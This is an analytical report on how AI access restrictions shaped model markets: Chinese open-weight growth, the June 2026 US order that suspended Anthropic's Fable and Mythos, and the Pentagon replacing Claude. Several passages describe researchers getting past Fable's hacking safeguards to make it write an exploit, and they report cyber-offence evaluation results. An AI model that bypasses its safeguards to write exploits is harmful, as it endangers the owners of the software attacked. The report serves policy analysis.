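*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models.

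| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of all downloads to date | 29% (March 2025) | 56% (March 2026) |
| Chinese share of new models adapted from existing ones | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
| Chinese share of open-weight traffic on OpenRouter | 2.8% (late 2024) | 73% (January 2026) |

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated systems may download the same small model thousands of times, while a large company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which are much weaker than Claude or ChatGPT. The download figures also leave out closed models, so they can't show whether anyone switched from an American API to a Chinese model.

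OpenRouter's data do include closed models. In the week to 22 November 2026, the platform handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they handled 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, the platform handled 7.18 trillion tokens a week, and only one of the top nine models was Chinese. Chinese models have been ahead every week since about the end of April, so their lead predates the June order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide. Yicai Global warns that these are not global market shares, because most AI companies also sell directly to customers.

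Claude models, however, lead in spending in most categories of paid work on OpenRouter, according to *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026). Coding accounts for 16% of all spending on the platform. Claude Opus 5.5 takes 22% of that coding spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 10%. DeepSeek's most popular model takes only 5%, although it handles 31% of the platform's tokens. Chinese models have won most of the cheap, high-volume work, while many customers still pay more for American models when mistakes are expensive. The customers Anthropic refuses therefore lose its models for the work in which those models are hardest to replace.

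### Other reasons for the growth

A customer on OpenRouter can choose Claude or ChatGPT from the same menu as DeepSeek. The limits on users in China don't affect most of these customers, and price is probably the main attraction of the Chinese models. A Gartner analyst quoted by 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, attributes the Chinese models' performance on the platform to cost efficiency. Some American companies have also moved work to Chinese models to save money, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), although they could have kept buying from OpenAI or Anthropic.

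Quality also affects demand, and Lambert and Brand point out that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because people who want an open-weight model tend to pick the best one. On the two public rankings they use, the best Chinese open-weight models overtook the best American ones in late 2024. Meta, whose Llama models had previously led the field, released few models in the following year. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, more than a month before Anthropic announced its ownership rule, so that rule can't have caused the change. OpenAI's block a year earlier could have contributed.

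Open weights are attractive partly because nobody can cut off a customer who has a copy. Developers elsewhere who saw OpenAI block China may have wanted the same protection. If so, the limits encouraged the use of Chinese models in countries they did not cover, but nobody has measured how often this happened.

Scientific papers allow a closer comparison between people inside and outside China. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for the models researchers used and compared papers that relied on a single model family. By 2026, 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China, after adjustment for field and date. In 2023, the shares were 2.2% and 0.3%.

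Restricted access to American APIs would help explain this gap, but the details suggest other causes too. Papers by authors with Chinese names at institutions outside China used Chinese open-weight models 15.4% of the time. Few of these authors would have faced location-based limits, yet their rate was 6.2 percentage points above that of papers with no link to China. Language, professional contacts or familiarity could explain the difference. Chinese institutions also used non-Chinese open-weight models slightly less than others (15.0% against 18.5%), even though they could have downloaded Llama for free to replace a blocked API. But researchers who lost access to ChatGPT may have chosen Qwen because it was better than Llama.

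The remaining 48% of papers from Chinese institutions used closed models. Many of those models were presumably American, so researchers seem to have kept considerable access despite the limits. But some papers describe work done long before publication, and some have co-authors abroad who could use the models legally. Dunivin says his data cannot separate the effect of access from those of price, performance, language and institutional support.

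In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often programmers copied public code projects related to language models before and after four American policy events between 2022 and 2024, three of them changes to export controls. After the events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American group. This fits the idea that restrictions push developers towards open software.

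But none of the four events was a limit imposed by an AI company. The study also guesses programmers' locations from the time of day they are active, and assigns 18 of the 24 hours to China. If the times are in UTC, as they are in GitHub's public records, those 18 hours include the whole European working day and the American morning. The larger increase may therefore have come partly from programmers outside China.

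### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Economists have studied one sudden block on an AI model in detail, though it was in Italy rather than China. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Researchers used records from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, to compare programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries.

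Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian users affiliated with an organisation were about 50% less likely to release finished software in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, but then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and Italians quickly began looking for ways around the ban.

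A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced these results with an analysis of more than 36,000 programmers over the first four working days of the ban. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two days, possibly because they had been spending time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

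In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 programmers for 16 weeks and found nearly the opposite for beginners. Productivity fell by 6.4% overall during the ban and by 15.2% among the newest users. Their results are probably a better guide to the effect of a lasting block, because most software takes longer than four days to write.

Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completed lines of code and remained legal. If many had, output should have fallen less in the programming languages that Copilot fully supported. It did fall less in those languages, by 5.2% compared with 8.5% in the others, but the difference is well within the margin of error, and the researchers conclude that there was no evidence of substantial switching.

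The Italian results are weak evidence about China in 2024. Italy's ban lasted only four weeks, so programmers had little reason to pay for a replacement or rebuild their software around one. Chinese customers faced a block with no end date, and Chinese developers were already competing for their business. The Italian studies also measured programmers' output, not which AI companies gained customers.

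### How much the limits contributed

No study isolates the effect of OpenAI's or Anthropic's limits on the growth of Chinese models. Total usage can't show the effect either, because any estimate depends heavily on how much the lost customers' use would have grown. As a rough calculation, if Anthropic's ownership rule cost it $300 million a year, at an average price of $3 per million tokens, its former customers would have needed about 1.9 trillion tokens a week from other suppliers. That is under 2% of what the six leading Chinese models handled on OpenRouter in one week of November 2026. But without the rule, those customers would probably have used Claude more each year. If their use had grown as fast as OpenRouter's total traffic over the past year, they would now need about 56 trillion tokens a week, or half of what the six models handle.

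Much of this demand would never have gone through OpenRouter, and some of the customers kept their access to Claude. The limits probably explain little of the growth outside China, where customers could choose freely. They could explain more of the growth among Chinese businesses, especially those that had paid for American models.

Researchers could use Anthropic's 50% threshold to test whether the rule moves companies to Chinese models. They could compare companies that are slightly more than half Chinese-owned with companies that are slightly less, before and after September 2025. If the two groups were otherwise similar, any extra move to Chinese models among the companies above the threshold would be the effect of the rule. The comparison would need records of which models each company used, and the AI and cloud companies that hold these records rarely publish them.

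## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic had chosen on its own to refuse customers in China, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable came back 19 days later. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

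### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend important software.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and its order reached Anthropic by letter at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order covered foreigners living in the United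 States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Older Claude models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is right, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable lost no ability to do the task that prompted the order.

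On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often and passes them to an older model, so customers got back a slightly worse product. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

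### A letter to one company

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for exports the published rules may not cover. The department normally uses these letters to stop an American firm from selling chips or chipmaking equipment to a particular Chinese customer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), this familiar method had never been used so broadly.

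*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the order. The first lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using that ground against every foreign person in every country.

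The letter also treated API access as an export, although BIS had long held that remote access is not one. Under BIS's opinions, renting chips remotely still did not count as an export in June 2026. A Chinese developer could therefore legally rent Nvidia hardware in Malaysia to train its own model, while a citizen of an allied country could not use Fable even for routine office work. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

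### The weights control that nobody enforced

A general control on AI models already existed on paper. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had created a category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. If an H100 sustains about 400 trillion calculations a second, 30,000 of them would need about three months to do that many.

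The rule exempted open-weight models, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. Customers could have downloaded a better open-weight model for free, so controlling a weaker closed model would have achieved little. As open-weight models improved, the exemption would cover more closed models.

BIS never enforced this control. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau removed category 4E091 in November 2026 through its rule on rented computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

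Even if enforced, the weights control would not have produced the June order, because it applied to sending someone the weights, and Fable's customers only sent requests to servers that held them. Since the repeal, the government has had no general rule for models and would have to rely on letters or write a new rule. Customers can plan around a published threshold, but they can't predict which model a private letter will cover next. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on technical measures once it knows which capabilities concern it.

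### Where Fable's customers went

A customer who lost Fable could use an older Claude model, switch to another American developer or try an open-weight model. The choice among other American developers' models was narrower than usual because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 remained on sale.

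No clean measurement of these choices exists. The closest is *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), which tallies weekly traffic on OpenRouter and concludes that Anthropic's customers switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM models.

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
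| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The figures fit the release of a strong new model better than they fit the order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and a strong new model attracts customers from all its competitors. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points between the second week and the fourth, but the combined share of the other four Chinese developers, which the order did not affect, fell by 8.5. The combined share of all five Chinese developers, including Z.ai, fell slightly, from 67.6% to 65.8%.

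The daily figures also suggest that the release caused the increase. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the order, customers sent Z.ai's older model 50 billion tokens, below its usual 63 billion. Z.ai's traffic jumped to 262 billion on Tuesday, when it announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday. Programmers who had just lost Fable may have been keener to try the new model, but the figures can't separate that effect from ordinary curiosity.

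Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the second week to 5.63 trillion in the fourth. That was roughly a fifth more than in the week before Fable came out, so most of its customers probably kept using older Claude models. If Anthropic had kept pace with the platform's growth after the second week, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the fourth. The shortfall of 0.9 trillion is less than half of what GLM handled that week, so even if every missing token went to GLM, most of GLM's traffic must have come from other sources.

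The tally gives Z.ai's share as zero in early June, though 63 billion tokens a day would have been nearly 2% of the total. The eight developers account for virtually all traffic in the first two weeks but only 95% in the last, which suggests that the tally missed smaller developers at first. If so, the tally exaggerates Anthropic's fall.

Spending data suggest that customers switched only briefly, if at all. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (Slash, 2026), which uses Slash's card transactions, reports that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July. OpenAI had therefore been ahead among Slash's customers in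 June, perhaps because some of them switched to it while Fable was off.

Another payments company, Ramp, found no lasting loss. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. The newsletter edition, *Cracks in the AI thesis*, reports that 6.1% of AI-using businesses paid for open-source platforms, up 0.2 points, and that first-time buyers still chose American developers. These businesses are American, and nobody has published comparable figures for foreign customers, who had more reason to fear a second order.

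Fable's later sales are a poor measure of lost trust. By August it accounted for only about 11% of business spending on Anthropic's models, but analysts and investors told Hammond this was mainly because it was expensive and older models could handle most tasks. They called political risk a secondary concern.

### What an open-weight model can replace

How well a restriction on AI models prevents hacking depends on how capable the alternative models are at hacking. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's new model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights under a custom licence.

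The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to making it run whatever code the attacker wants (arbitrary code execution). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but never achieved arbitrary code execution. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

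The second test is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to conquer, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Results for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model available during the June order, come from the same assessment:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | far higher |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
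| Whole network conquered, out of 10 attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |

On the network test, an attacker can make up for a weaker model by trying more often. If each attempt with Kimi K3 has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as a single attempt with the best closed models. Repeated attempts can also be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full attempt costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and a real company might notice the first failed attempt.

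Repetition may not help at all with code execution. Two half-speed chips do the work of one good chip, but a thousand failed exploits don't add up to a working one. If Kimi K3 can never finish the job, its quality-adjusted cost is infinite and the tariff equivalent has no ceiling. (None in 41 doesn't prove that. Kimi K3 could succeed as often as 7% of the time and still fail all 41 tasks about once in twenty tests.)

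The order's effect therefore depended heavily on the task. Mythos had no open-weight equivalent for writing exploits against well-protected software, so a foreign attacker or defender without access to it or another top closed model lost a lot. Many models could find simple bugs. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so switching could save money. The order also cut off ordinary programming help, which was what most Fable customers wanted. The arrangement after 1 July matches the restrictions to the danger more closely, because Mythos is limited to approved organisations and Fable is sold with stronger safeguards.

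Even this gap may not last. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. A restriction can give defenders that time to fix their software, but it can't keep the capability scarce for years unless the gap widens. AISI cautions that the same lag may not apply to the large advances in closed models in April 2026, and Kimi K3's failures three months later suggest that those advances are harder to copy.

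*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, University of Surrey, 2026) points out an important flaw in the comparison. The testers turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get much less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal who moves from Fable to an open-weight model gets an assistant that is less skilled but refuses less, and the developer can't monitor or withdraw it.

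### Fear of the next order

Foreign governments reacted strongly in public. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, predicted in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* that countries might turn to Chinese AI. CEPA, another think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking elsewhere, but that claim still needs purchasing data to support it.

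Documented actions are fewer and smaller. Legion LegalTech sued. Two programming tools, Cline and Kilo Code, added GLM-5.2 on the day it came out, though they might have done so without the order. OpenRouter began selling a service that combines several models, promising performance close to Fable's at half the price. The British government kept testing models jointly with the Americans. No allied government moved its business to another supplier in any of these cases.

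A brief cutoff can affect purchases for years by changing what buyers expect. Suppose a foreign company's yearly work costs 100 with an American model and 110, adjusted for quality, with an alternative. A sudden cutoff would cost it another 200 in stopped work and hurried rewriting. Spending 3 a year to keep a tested backup would reduce that loss to 30.

| Plan | Expected cost if the yearly risk of a cut is 1% | Expected cost if the risk is 10% |
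|---|---|---|
| American model alone | 102 | 120 |
| American model with a backup | 103.3 | 106 |
| Alternative alone | 110 | 110 |

Before June, a company that put the risk of losing access at 1% would have used the American model alone. If the order raised its estimate to 10%, using that model alone became the worst plan, even though access had returned. In this example, the cheapest response is to keep the American model and buy a backup, which would barely show in usage figures. Poe Zhao, quoted by Reuters, likewise expected developers to send some of their work to GLM-5.2 without replacing American models overnight. But companies with a working backup can switch within hours, so a second order would divert far more demand than the first.

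Governments may pay much more than companies for this kind of insurance. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the June order to American control of GPS. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility helped persuade even its European allies to build their own system, Galileo. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

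A national rival to Fable would be harder to build than a satellite system. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90% of the necessary computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper measures for most countries, such as negotiating guaranteed access, sharing capacity regionally and running open-weight models on domestic machines.

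### If China restricts its models too

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this insurance depends on the Chinese government. Compliance Week argued in August 2026 that China could control which models leave the country by adding very little to its existing rules. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters.

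AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

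The American order in June stopped people from using a model through an API, whereas the Chinese draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad and doesn't limit API access. A French bank could keep sending requests to servers in China, though Beijing could later block that access, but it might not be able to run the same model in its own data centre, where nobody else could switch it off.

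Customers would keep the weights they already have, but those weights would become outdated. If the best open-weight model trails by four to seven months today and no better one appears for a year, the gap will grow to 16 to 19 months. That would hardly matter for sorting email, but a company defending its network against attackers with newer models would have to return to an American developer or find an open-weight supplier in a third country.

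Beijing has a commercial reason not to restrict access to Chinese models. Each time Washington cuts off access to American models, foreign customers have a reason to try Chinese ones, and Chinese developers would lose that advantage if their own government looked just as unpredictable. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing's view could change if, for example, someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Washington might also restrict Chinese models. After Kimi K3 appeared, American officials accused Moonshot of training it on Fable's answers and discussed limiting the model's use in the United States, according to Just Security. Moonshot denies the accusation, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have had much influence on Kimi K3.

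If both governments restrict their models, customers elsewhere lose the alternative that kept the harm from the June order small. Running older open-weight models in their own countries would still protect them from a sudden cutoff, but they would need chips, and most of the best chips are American. That dependence is at least slower to exploit, because installed chips keep working after a government stops sales.

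## Limits on military use and the Pentagon's turn to other developers

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The department could turn to other American developers, and by October it had replaced Claude. Anthropic was restricting how a customer used its model, and the third market was rival firms in the same country.

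### What each side asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always excluded the two disputed uses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

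That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining limits but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department regularly acquires commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. An AI model could search them far faster than human analysts.

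The department did not want a supplier to have a say over lawful operations. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that commanders face too much uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the department had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

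### The penalties and the two court rulings

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

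The Pentagon agreement brought in at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. The threat to its business with other customers was much larger. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

In August, the California district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and set aside one designation. The court found that Anthropic cannot alter, shut down or observe a model once the department has deployed it. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

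A month later, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority read this to include a developer that openly trains restrictions into its model, whatever its motives. It accepted that Anthropic might have no hidden switch, but noted that the department would need newer versions of Claude and that Anthropic trains each of them. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and deception. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

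On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. Even a complete victory would not restore the contract, because the California ruling leaves the department free to choose its suppliers.

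### What the replacement contracts allow

By 23 February, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum, Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to supply its Grok model for classified systems. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Google followed in late April. On 1 May, the department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Several of the eight mainly sell chips or cloud services, and one, Reflection, had not yet released a model. The main substitutes for Claude were therefore models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the department was testing in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

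OpenAI published the central passages of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Information made parts of Google's contract public, as eWeek reported in *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | no mass surveillance | no intentional domestic surveillance, even with purchased data | "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
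| Autonomous weapons | no lethal autonomous warfare | no independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires a human | "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Control after deployment | none | OpenAI runs and updates its own safety filters | Google adjusts its filters at the government's request |

OpenAI's clause on weapons forbids much less than Anthropic's did. No American law bans lethal autonomous weapons, according to Warren, and department policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If the department relaxed that policy, the clause might forbid even less. OpenAI says its contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing. The published text gives a date for the department's directive on testing such weapons, but its wording on human control includes no date.

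OpenAI's terms on surveillance are closer to Anthropic's. Three days after the break with Anthropic, OpenAI and the department added the wording on purchased data, which addresses much of Anthropic's concern. They also agreed that the department's intelligence agencies would need a separate contract. But the ban covers only "intentional" surveillance, so it may not apply to data about Americans that the department collects while watching someone else.

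OpenAI also has more ways to enforce its limits. It supplies its models only through the cloud, where its filters can block a request, and its engineers work alongside the department's staff. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which cloud-only supply does not provide. A drone with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud, though OpenAI's filters might prevent this. Anthropic had a stricter promise from the department but could not see whether the department kept it. The department had labelled Anthropic a security risk partly for its supposed power to change its model, yet it accepted OpenAI, which has more power over a deployed model.

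In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Anthropic later apologised for the memo, which he wrote within hours of the company losing the government's business.

Google's reported terms are the weakest of the three. They cover both uses that Anthropic forbids, but Google has no right to veto lawful decisions, and the phrase about human oversight may qualify the limit on surveillance as well as the one on weapons. The other suppliers' terms are not public. In July, Warren asked Hegseth to provide all of the contracts and to say whether he had offered any of Anthropic's rivals terms that he refused to give Anthropic.

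Rival developers thus partly copied Anthropic's limits but weakened them, especially on weapons. No public evidence shows that the department has used a replacement model for either forbidden purpose. OpenAI says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any.

### When a single supplier's limit binds

As with an export ban, one supplier's limits cost the buyer no more than the cheapest way around them. Suppose Anthropic's limits cost the Pentagon $10 million a year in forgone uses. The best rival model has no such limits but is otherwise worth $4 million a year less, and switching to it costs $30 million once. The Pentagon gains $6 million a year by switching and recovers the switching cost in five years. If the rival instead has looser limits that cost the Pentagon $7 million a year, switching saves only $3 million a year in forgone uses and loses $4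 million in quality, so the Pentagon has no financial reason to switch, even if the move itself were free.

The limit's effect therefore depends on what every capable rival does. If each of four rivals has an independent 80% chance of insisting on the same terms, the chance that all four do is 41%. Each refusal also makes the contract more valuable to whoever accepts it, because the last willing supplier can win all the work. A penalty for refusing gives rivals another reason to accept. Anthropic argued in its petition that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

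The department could also have kept Claude for the work Anthropic allowed and hired a rival for the two forbidden uses, which would have been cheaper. Instead it replaced Claude everywhere, so most of the diversion came from the government's own ban on Anthropic. In terms of the three-country model, the buyer put an infinite tariff on one supplier because that supplier would not sell for every purpose.

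### How hard Claude was to replace

The department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products. The department was still testing replacements in June. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials in September expected to move the last classified work off Anthropic's products by October. The Korean outlet iNews24, citing the BBC, reported in October that the department had stopped using Claude after missing an end-of-August target. Claude was built into several systems, including Maven, a Palantir-run data platform that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

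Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months. The lawsuits probably added little to that time, since the California court's temporary order in March expressly allowed the department to move to other suppliers. The difficulty of switching gave Anthropic's limits some force for a while, but it was not enough to make the department accept them.

Contractors had to switch as well. Trade associations told the court that some of their members would have to re-engineer products to keep their defence contracts. One Anthropic partner that had been paying the company millions of dollars a year moved to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

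The government was slower to give up Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos. In April, after the designations, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, started using it, according to news reports cited by the district court. A buyer that calls a supplier a security risk may still use its product where the substitutes are much worse, as they were for hacking.

The Pentagon has since made it easier to switch between developers. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. Several models are already approved for classified networks, so the next developer to refuse a contract term will probably have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

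### Whether refusing alone achieves anything

The argument against a lone refusal is that it changes who does the work without preventing it, and may leave a less careful developer in charge. xAI had agreed to supply the department before Anthropic's deadline, and OpenAI agreed within hours of it. Google, the last of the three main substitutes to sign, accepted the loosest known terms, as expected when suppliers compete for one buyer. Anthropic also lost its influence over ordinary military work it did not object to. Its staff can no longer help the department correct Claude's mistakes, and the department now has other models if Anthropic's next proposal is also too strict. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

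But if Anthropic had accepted, the department would have had a very capable model with neither limit. Refusing could make the outcome worse only if the replacement makes more errors, or if Anthropic could have restrained the department while supplying it. The second possibility is doubtful because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude.

Anthropic's public refusal may also have set a standard for other developers. OpenAI adopted both of Anthropic's limits as "red lines", added a third on high-stakes automated decisions, and asked the department to offer every developer the same terms. Stricter surveillance wording was added just after the dispute became public, which suggests that the publicity helped. Anthropic's exclusion may have helped OpenAI bargain too, since it left the department with one fewer strong supplier. By late April the department had more suppliers to choose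 from, and Google won fewer concessions. However, OpenAI says several leading developers already shared its red lines, so it might have asked for them anyway. Any such standard isn't legally binding. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) warns that without legislation, the contracts could remain open to loopholes.

A developer can also refuse because it doesn't want to take part, a reason that holds even if a rival takes the whole contract. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". It was not refusing military work in general, though. Before the break, one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Its argument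 about autonomous weapons also rested partly on reliability. That argument would weaken as models improve, and refusing on those grounds doesn't protect people from a rival's unreliable model.

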